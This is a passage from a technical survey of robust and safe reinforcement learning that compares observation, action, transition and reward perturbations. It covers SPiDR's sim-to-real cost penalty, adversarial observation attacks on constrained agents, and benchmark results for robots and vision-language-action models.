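SPiDR is for trainers who have a controllable simulator but do not fully trust it. Domain randomisation, which trains over many simulated settings, may still underestimate the real cost. As and colleagues construct an example in which, for one choice of numbers, an action leads to a costly state with probability 0.6 in every simulator and 0.7 in reality. If the cost budget allows 0.6 but not 0.7, domain randomisation accepts the action and the real system breaks the constraint.

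Their remedy is to add a penalty for uncertainty to the cost. Suppose the real and simulated next-state distributions are a Wasserstein distance D apart, and the expected future cost changes by at most L per unit of distance. The error at one step then changes the future cost by at most γLD, so adding γLD to the cost at every step covers the whole difference in cost between simulation and reality. As and colleagues add γLD/(1−γ), with the largest D among the simulators, which is also safe but stricter than necessary. They prove that any policy that meets the constraint with the added cost also meets it in reality.

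Neither L nor D is known in advance. SPiDR therefore runs several simulators with different physics from the same state and action, sums the variances of their next-state predictions over all dimensions, and multiplies the sum by a chosen weight. As and colleagues show that a suitable weight makes this penalty large enough with high probability. They assume that the real dynamics are close to the average simulator, that the state space is bounded, and that the predictions always keep some minimum spread. Without the last assumption, the penalty could vanish where it is needed. For example, if every simulator has a level floor and the real floor slopes, the simulators may all make the same wrong prediction.

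As and colleagues then tested the policies on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with no further training on the hardware. SPiDR met the constraint on both. Domain randomisation met it in simulation but clearly violated it on the real machines. With RAMU's default settings, the Go1 followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the others, while with SPiDR it completed every trial. Unlike RAMU, SPiDR trained on varied physics, so the result does not show that its penalty would beat RAMU's weighting if both could train that way. The two performed comparably on the simulated tasks that RAMU's developers had used.

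Chen and colleagues tested SPiDR on a simulated robot arm that opens a drawer. SPiDR scored 99.6% on the task, and 84% of its episodes stayed within a cost budget for joint limits. An agent trained with domain randomisation scored the same but never stayed within the budget. Because that agent had no cost constraint in training, the comparison shows that robust task performance does not ensure safety. It does not show how much SPiDR's penalty contributed.

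### False observations that raise the reward

If a car's speedometer reads too low, the car will arrive early and break the speed limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), a different team from the developers of ARRLC, show in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that this is a general weakness of constrained problems. They call a policy tempting if its return is higher than that of the best policy within the cost budget. Every tempting policy breaks the constraint, because no policy within the budget has a higher return than the best one. So if false observations raise the return of an optimal safe policy, they also push its cost over the limit, and users who monitor only the return would see an improvement.

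Liu and colleagues prove that if tempting policies exist and the agent may switch between policies at random, the best safe policy uses its whole cost budget, which leaves no slack to absorb such errors. In the signal example with costs of 0.3, two such policies earn 0.933 and cost exactly 0.25. One acts on either signal with probability 5/6. The other always acts on A and acts on B with probability 2/3. An adversary that always shows A makes the second policy act every time, which raises its cost to 0.3, while the first still costs 0.25.

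Liu and colleagues use the perturbations of the state-adversarial MDP and bound the extra cost they can cause. Like the bound on lost return, this bound grows with the change in action probabilities that a false observation can cause, and it quickly becomes uninformative. Suppose γ = 0.99, costs lie between 0 and 1, and the probability of entering an unsafe state in one step is at most 0.1. If the total variation distance between the action distributions under the true and false observations is 0.001, the bound on extra cost is about 28. At a distance of 0.01, it is 983, although no policy can have a total discounted cost above 100.

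Two attacks exploit the weakness: one shows the agent the observation that leads it to the action with the highest reward value, and the other shows the observation that leads it to the action with the highest cost value. The defence uses a Lagrangian version of PPO to train the agent under one of these attacks, and increases the perturbation radius during training. This doesn't require changing the physics, but the agent has to act on false observations, which can be expensive or dangerous on a real machine. A policy that meets the constraint under the exact form of the highest-cost attack meets it under every attack within the radius, but the attacks in the experiments only approximate that form.

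Liu and colleagues tested cars, drones and four-legged robots that earn reward for running fast or in a circle. The robots incur costs for leaving a safe area or, in the running task, for speeding. The table gives averages over five training runs. "Smoothed" agents were trained with Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty, and "attack-trained" agents were trained against the reward-raising attack. The last two columns show results under that same attack.

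| Task | Agent | Reward, no attack | Cost, no attack | Reward, attack | Cost, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | Standard | 561 | 0.2 | 625 | 184.1 |
| Car, run | Smoothed | 534 | 0.0 | 567 | 11.8 |
| Car, run | Attack-trained | 498 | 0.0 | 552 | 0.0 |
| Ant, run | Standard | 703 | 1.3 | 714 | 120.7 |
| Ant, run | Smoothed | 700 | 0.7 | 724 | 122.7 |
| Ant, run | Attack-trained | 596 | 0.0 | 679 | 1.6 |
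| Car, circle | Standard | 447 | 1.3 | 296 | 89.2 |
| Car, circle | Smoothed | 436 | 0.3 | 469 | 94.2 |
| Car, circle | Attack-trained | 275 | 0.0 | 281 | 1.7 |

The smoothness penalty did much to protect returns in earlier tests, but it failed to protect the constraint in two of these three tasks. When an agent is already at the edge of its cost budget, a small change in its actions is enough to exceed it. Attack training kept the cost low in all three tasks, but it also reduced the reward earned when there was no attack, by 39% for the circling car.

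The reward-raising attack lowered the standard circling car's return by a third and still caused many violations, so the pursuit of higher reward explains only part of the damage. An older attack that maximizes the change in the action often lowered the return without raising the cost, because a robot that performs badly may also stay away from danger. A test that searches only for low returns can therefore miss the observations that make an agent unsafe.

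*TCRL* (2026) addresses false observations that are linked over time. It trains a separate network to estimate the worst-case cost and requires this estimate, instead of the expected cost, to stay below the limit. As in WocaR-RL, the worst case covers actions that false observations could induce, not changes in the environment's physics.

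## How the effects of the perturbations compare

A robot may fall because a sensor gave a wrong reading, a motor received the wrong command, or the floor was slippery. For a fixed policy, these causes can have the same effect, since each changes the probabilities of the next state. They differ in which changes they can produce and in how the agent can protect itself.

### From observations to actions to transitions

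Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into separate factors. Besides the distribution of starting states, these are the probability p(o|s) of observing o in state s, the action probabilities, the transition kernel and the reward. If the agent acts only on its current observation, the probability of moving from s to s' is

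P_π(s'|s) = Σ p(o|s) · π(a|o) · P(s'|s,a)

where the sum runs over observations and actions.

An observation perturbation changes only p(o|s). The environment never receives the observation, so the perturbation only changes the agent's action probabilities in s, as a policy perturbation does. A policy perturbation changes the weights on the outcomes of the available actions, which has the same effect as changing the transition kernel and changing the expected reward to match. Action replacement and action disturbance also have this effect. Wibowo and colleagues use a for the action before any noise, so they classify action noise as a change in the transition dynamics.

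A perturbation's budget at one step of this chain also bounds its effect at the next. If a perturbation changes the action probabilities in every state by at most δ in total variation distance, it changes the joint probabilities of the next state and reward by at most δ too. The second change may be smaller, and it is zero if all the actions have the same outcome.

Perturbing the reward changes a fixed policy's return but not the sequence of states and actions. Some change in the reward can lower that return as much as a given change in the transition kernel, such as a slippery floor, but it won't make the robot fall, as the floor may. This matters under a safety constraint because the cost depends on what the robot does. During training, false rewards can also change the robot's behaviour by changing the policy it learns.

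### The guarantee holds in one direction

Each step of the chain leads to a larger set of possible changes. Suppose a policy's return stays above 5 whenever the joint probabilities of next state and reward change by at most δ. Its return then also stays above 5 whenever the action probabilities change by at most δ, including when false observations cause the change.

The reverse does not hold, because a heavy load can lead to next states that no action produces in the nominal environment. A guarantee against false observations or altered actions therefore does not cover the load. An agent trained on those perturbations may still cope with the load, but only a test can show whether it does.

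The chain also assumes a fixed policy. Two perturbations can make the same agent err equally often but require different responses. In the signal example, the agent should wait if half of its signals are false, but should keep matching if an adversary replaces half of its actions.

An agent can shrink the set of environments implied by false observations by reacting less to what it observes. It can also shrink a KL ball around its policy by acting less randomly. But it can't reduce the probability that its actions are replaced or the weight of its load.

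The table compares the perturbations. "Intervention" means showing the agent false observations or executing altered actions during training. None of the perturbations requires control over the physics.

| Perturbation | Environments it implies | Best policy | Access needed | Changes not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Outcomes of the actions the policy would take on false observations | May need randomness or memory, and may depend on the starting state | Logged data for a smoothness penalty, intervention for adversarial training | Outcomes that no available action produces |
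| Next state, any state | A jump to any state with probability R | Deterministic, the same as with a shorter horizon | Interaction | Small shifts at every step |
| Next state, neighbours | A jump to a neighbouring state with probability R | Deterministic | Interaction and a record of neighbours | Accidents that the agent has never observed |
| Next state, nearby | A shift of up to ε in every next state | Deterministic | Interaction | Rare large shifts |
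| Action replacement | Outcome and reward of another action with probability ρ | Deterministic | Intervention, or interaction that includes harmful actions | Small permanent faults |
| Action disturbance | Outcome and reward of a nearby action at every step | May need randomness | Interaction, sometimes with intervention | Many changes to parts without motors, and delays |
| Policy weights | Outcomes of policies with nearby weights | No general result | Interaction | Forces that no change in the weights can imitate |
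| Reward | Nominal transitions with altered rewards | Often random | Interaction or logged data | Most changes in transitions |
| Cost | Nominal transitions with higher costs | May need randomness to use the whole budget | Interaction or logged data | Changes in transitions |

Methods that perturb the next state can also learn from logged data if the log covers the relevant actions. RFQI, an algorithm that Chen and colleagues include in RobustRLlib, does this for a total variation set.

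### The same examples under different perturbations

The next table collects the results for the two examples. Each value is the highest return the agent can guarantee within the stated budget. Signal values use γ = 0.9.

| Perturbation | Signal: best policy | Signal: value | Two routes: best first move | Two routes: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Match | 10 | Short | 10 |
| False observation of the signal, or of edge and field | Wait | 6 | Short | 10 |
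| Jump to any state, R = 0.1 | Match | 10 | Short | 4.3 |
| Jump to a neighbour, R = 0.1 | Match | 10 | Long | 7.18 |
| Real change of signal, or real move between edge and field | Match | 10 | Either | 8 |
| Action replacement, ρ = 0.1 | Match | 9 | Long | 7.18 |
| Policy change within total variation distance 0.1 | Match | 9 | Long | 7.18 |
| Policy change within any KL radius | Match | 10 | Short | 10 |
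| Reward change, KL penalty with β = 2 (signal) or 0.1 (routes) | Match with probability 0.63 | 6.81 | Long, slightly more often | 4.19 |
| Costs up to 0.1 higher | Match with probability 5/6 | 9.33 | – | – |

The comparison omits action disturbance because it needs continuous actions, and it omits weight perturbation because the agents have no neural network. The budgets are not equivalent, so a lower value does not mean one kind of perturbation is more harmful than another.

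A lower value also does not mean that the agent acts more cautiously, as the two kinds of jump in the two-route example show. To make an agent avoid dangerous places, a trainer therefore needs a perturbation that does more harm there than elsewhere.

The agent also needs protection against different perturbations in the two examples. False observations change the best policy only in the signal example, and action replacement changes it only in the two-route example.

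### Equal noise levels are not equal disturbances

Experiments usually set the size of a perturbation by its numerical level. Robust-Gymnasium, a collection of test environments by Shangding Gu and coauthors, can disturb observations, actions, rewards and the environment itself. Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse its results for PPO on HalfCheetah, where the agent averaged 5,751 without noise. The noise was Gaussian, with mean 0 and the standard deviation shown.

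| Noise | Return at 0.10 | Change | Return at 0.15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On observations, during the test | 901 | −84% | 616 | −89% |
| On actions, during the test | 3,790 | −34% | 3,072 | −47% |
| On rewards, during training | 6,812 | +18% | 6,351 | +10% |

Wibowo and colleagues warn that equal standard deviations need not mean equally strong changes. The table therefore may not show that false observations are more dangerous than changed actions or that false rewards are harmless, though its results seem to suggest both.

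The policy determines how much observation noise reaches the motors. For example, a cart controller might apply the force u = −3x − 4v, where x is the position and v is the velocity. If the readings of x and v have independent noise with standard deviation 0.1, the force has noise with standard deviation 0.1 · √(3² + 4²) = 0.5. Noise of 0.1 on each observation is then as strong as noise of 0.5 on the action. A controller that reacts half as strongly would reduce the force noise to 0.25.

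Sensor readings also have different scales. An error of 0.1 is large for a joint angle that varies by 0.3 radians but negligible for a speed that varies by 10 metres per second. RobustRLlib therefore includes a type of noise that is proportional to each reading's usual spread.

The reward noise result is not comparable with the others. The first two rows are for one trained policy tested under noise, while the last row is for policies trained with noise and tested in an undisturbed environment. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the baseline agent earned about 5.75 per step, and noise of 0.1 is less than 2% of that. The noise also averages to zero, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The higher returns may reflect differences between training runs. But when Lee and Yoon trained PPO on Walker2d with reward noise of the same size, its return fell by more than half.

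The ranking of perturbations also depends on the task. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robot hands to play the piano. Of the six kinds of perturbation it tested on PPO, changes to the actions and to the hands' starting position reduced performance the most. Changes in gravity and friction generally mattered less. The harm from observation noise may be limited because the noise affects the agent's readings of the hands and keys but not its information about which fingers should play which keys.

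Even for a single camera, the size of the change in the image is a poor guide to how much performance will fall. Chen and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest level tested, blur changed the image by only 13% but reduced performance to a third of normal, since it removes the sharp edges the task depends on. Changes in brightness altered the same images about seven times as much but had almost no effect on performance.

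### Two possible common scales

Matching perturbations by their effect on the return can make the comparison fairer. A tester picks a reference policy and increases each perturbation until that policy loses the same share of its return, for example a third, then compares other agents at those levels. In the HalfCheetah experiment, action noise of 0.10 caused a loss of 34%. If the loss grows with the noise, the matching level of observation noise is well below 0.10.

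This method works for any perturbation that changes the return, including changes in physics. But the matched levels depend on the reference policy. A policy that reacts strongly to its sensors would give a lower level for observation noise than one that reacts weakly. The tester should use the same levels for all agents, because recalibrating them for each agent would hide the differences in robustness that the test is meant to measure.

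The other option is to match perturbations by how much they change the action probabilities. A standard identity for the difference between two policies' returns gives the bound

loss of value ≤ δ · D / (1−γ)

where δ is the largest total variation distance between the intended and the executed action probabilities in any state, and D is the largest gap between two action values in the same state under the unperturbed policy. In the signal example D = 1 for an agent that always matches, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is 10δ. Replacing a tenth of its actions with mistakes costs exactly 1, and showing it only false signals costs exactly 10.

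The bound also improves on the earlier one for false observations. For the agent that earns nothing after its first mistake and errs with probability 0.001 per step, D is 100 and the bound is 10, compared with 19.8 for the earlier bound. The actual loss is 9.1.

Total variation distance is less useful for deterministic policies with continuous actions, because even a tiny shift in torque gives the maximum distance of 1. A tester can use the average distance between the intended and executed actions instead. Neither measure covers changes in rewards or physics, because these leave the action probabilities unchanged. Equally large changes in action can also do very different amounts of harm. In the two-route example, a sideways move is far more harmful at the edge than in the field, and the bound reflects this difference only through D.

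### Seventeen algorithms under the same tests

Most robust methods have been tested mainly on the perturbation they were designed for. To compare them more broadly, Chen and colleagues tested 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones in 273 perturbation settings. They trained each algorithm with its own procedure, usually five times, then tested the finished policies without further learning. They ran 20 episodes per setting in most tests and converted the returns to a fixed scale, typically with 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert.

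The main comparison covers 14 robust algorithms and the 6 standard ones in 220 of these settings. The tasks are walking, manipulation, navigation and driving. Most settings change the physics, such as gravity, body shape, motor strength or friction. At the mildest of four levels, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher on average than the standard ones. Both groups scored lower at the strongest level, where the robust algorithms led by 5.1 points.

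Part of this lead comes from the algorithms that the robust methods build on, so Chen and colleagues also compare each method with its own base algorithm, where a match exists. Among methods that learn through interaction, those that only change how the agent learns gained 5.5 points over their base algorithms (95% interval 2.8 to 8.3). Those that train the agent in altered physics gained 6.6 points (95% interval 3.8 to 9.6).

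These results suggest that training can make an agent more robust to changed physics even without a controllable simulator. However, two of the first group's three methods are versions of ATLA, which trained for about 5 million steps, while ordinary PPO trained for 2 million, so some of their gain may come from the extra training.

The gains were smaller for methods that learn from logged data. Three methods that train on futures generated by a learned model scored 9.8 points above the average standard algorithm, but only 2.5 points above their own base algorithm. The interval for the 2.5-point gain includes zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets may contain too little experience relevant to the tested perturbations. Offline methods also tend to avoid actions that are rare in the log, which may limit how far they can adapt.

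Domain randomisation shows how much the result depends on the range of the tests. On the walking robots, one version varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% during training. The tests changed them by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the strongest, so the mildest level was at the edge of the training range and all the others were outside it.

### When protection transfers

Chen and colleagues tested another 44 settings on Hopper, changing observations, actions, physics and timing separately. Among the methods that learn through interaction, domain randomisation with SAC did best under changed physics and delayed actions. ATLA with a smoothness penalty and a recurrent network did best under false observations and changed actions. Each of these two methods led in the category its developers had targeted and in one they had not. The best offline method differed between categories.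 Chen and colleagues conclude that the type of perturbation a method is meant to handle does not reliably predict which types it handles well.

ATLA may succeed with changed actions because its agent trains on false observations. These sometimes lead the agent to take the wrong action, so it gets practice in recovering even though nothing disturbs its actions directly. Training with only a smoothness penalty doesn't provide this practice.

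No method in the library trains by replacing the agent's actions or mixing a disturbance into them. ATLA's lead therefore doesn't show that training with false observations prepares an agent for altered actions better than training with altered actions would. ATLA's longer training and recurrent network may also have helped.

Training with altered actions may not protect against false observations either. A policy trained to control a cart under disturbed forces may learn to react strongly to the position reading, because quick corrections cancel the disturbance. If the reading is wrong, the same reaction produces a large error.

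Several results for changed physics are more encouraging. Tessler and colleagues' agents, which trained with altered actions, beat ordinary DDPG in most tasks when the robots' masses changed. SCPO, which perturbs next states, scored higher than action replacement in most of Kuang and colleagues' tests. Training for a flat optimum also helped when mass or friction changed. But these tests used moderate changes to simulated robots, and the theory does not guarantee these improvements.

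SCPO's advantage when a walking robot's mass changed did not carry over to the piano task, which used different perturbations. Xu and colleagues compared SCPO with PPO, SAC and two other algorithms under noise on actions and, separately, on rewards. Ordinary SAC, on which SCPO is based, and a variant called A2PSAC performed better than the rest.

Robustness to one kind of image change may not extend to another. Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse tests of a simulated robot hand from RL-ViGen, a benchmark for agents that learn from images. Under the strongest colour changes, the method PIE-G lost about 30% of its success rate, while the method SGQN lost 64%. Under the strongest camera changes, PIE-G lost more than SGQN, 81% compared with 43%. These percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues had to estimate the undisturbed success rates from published graphs, but the reversal is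 large.

These comparisons assume that the tester knows what has changed. Wibowo and colleagues show that an agent may be unable to tell. Suppose it starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and its camera shows a mirror image. It still sees "left" at the start 70% of the time, so its initial observations don't reveal either change. Once it moves, it can detect the mirroring because its own movements appear reversed.

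### Combining perturbations

A trainer who doesn't know what will change could prepare the agent for several perturbations at once. How much this reduces the agent's return depends on whether the perturbations call for different behaviour. In the two-route example with ρ = 0.1, action replacement already makes the agent take the long route and go forward. Adding an adversary that makes the agent confuse the edge with the field changes neither the policy nor its value of 7.18.

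In the signal example, an agent that prepares for both false signals and action replacement should wait, which guarantees 5.4. If false signals never occur, matching would have guaranteed 9, so preparing for them lowers the guarantee by 3.6.

Lutter, Belousov and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies*, address this problem by giving each perturbation its own adversary and budget. Their method uses a model of the dynamics, so it is not a way to train without one, but the model makes the differences between the adversaries explicit. The state x changes at the rate

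ẋ = a(x;θ) + B(x;θ) · u

where u is the action, a describes how the system moves on its own, B describes the effect of the action, and θ contains physical parameters such as masses. Each adversary adds a bounded quantity ξ in a different place:

- The state adversary adds ξ to the rate of change itself, which can represent physical effects that the model leaves out.
- The action adversary adds ξ to u, as a faulty motor would.
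- The observation adversary replaces x with x + ξ on the right-hand side while the agent still acts on x.
- The model adversary adds ξ to θ, for example to make a part heavier.

In the observation adversary's equation, x is the sensor reading and x + ξ is the true state. The equation is exact for a constant sensor offset. If the offset varies over time, its rate of change also affects the reading, and the equation leaves this out.

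Lutter and colleagues point out that one adversary with a large enough set could produce all four effects, but the agent would then become too cautious. For example, an error in the force on the cart changes only how fast its velocity changes. A state adversary strong enough to imitate that error could also make the cart drift while its velocity is zero, if the adversary's set allows equal changes in every direction. The agent would have to prepare for this drift even though no motor fault can cause it.

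Because the model has this simple form, Lutter and colleagues can calculate the best action and the worst disturbance from the slope of the value function, without a search. They trained policies in simulation and ran them on two real machines, a cart that balances a pole and a rotating pendulum. When they changed the pendulum's masses, the robust version performed better than the non-robust version and the deep reinforcement learning algorithms they tested. A trainer who has a model can thus use adversaries that match specific faults. Without a model, a trainer can still perturb observations and actions separately but cannot apply the model adversary.

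*RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that developed the state-adversarial MDP) continues training a vision-language-action model with PPO, without a dynamics model. It adds noise to the model's images and actions and uses two penalties. One makes the probability of an action less sensitive to small changes in the observation. The other discourages large changes in the average action from one training update to the next. The table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The first two columns are averages over several types of image change and three levels of action noise. The last column combines rotated images with action noise of 0.1.

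| Model | Image changes | Action noise | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, imitation only | 80.6 | 53.5 | 69.5 |
| RIPT-VLA, reinforcement learning without the penalties | 80.8 | 50.5 | 78.2 |
| RobustVLA | 82.5 | 54.8 | 78.7 |
| RobustVLA with adaptive noise | 82.2 | 54.7 | 82.1 |

When both perturbations were present, RobustVLA beat RIPT-VLA by only 0.5 points. Its lead grew to 3.9 points with adaptive noise, which becomes stronger when the model succeeds often and weaker when it fails often. Almost all the improvement from adaptive noise came from one of the four task groups, where success rose from 68.2% to 82.0%. In another group, success fell from 83.0% to 79.2%.

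The team also derives a bound on the lost return to justify the penalties. The bound adds the model's initial error, its sensitivity to observations times the observation error, the total change in the policy during training, and the action noise. The first penalty reduces sensitivity to observations and so protects against false images. The second reduces only the policy's change during training. The term for action noise stays the same whatever the agent learns, so the bound does not show that the second penalty protects against action noise. The whole sum is also multiplied by a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If small errors grow by 10% per step, this factor is almost 14,000 after 100 steps. Removing either penalty lowered the success rate in one of the task groups, which is better evidence for the penalties than the bound.

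Agents can fail badly under a combination of perturbations that they have not trained on. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online method from their comparison (ATLA with a smoothness penalty) and the strongest offline method (RORL) under several perturbations at once. On Hopper, they combined new masses, friction and motor strengths with pushes, torque noise and delayed actions. On a robot arm that pushes an object, they combined new physics with sensor noise, irregular timing and a displaced goal. Both agents fell below half of their normal score, and the combined perturbations lowered scores more than any one of them did alone.

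Changed physics hurt performance the most on both tasks, but the perturbations varied widely in size. On the robot arm, joint damping could rise to 1,800 times its normal value, while the sensor noise was only an eighth of each reading's usual spread. On Hopper, delays alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot falls if its corrections come too late. To compensate for delays, the agent would need a record of its earlier commands, which perturbing its observations or actions during training would not provide.
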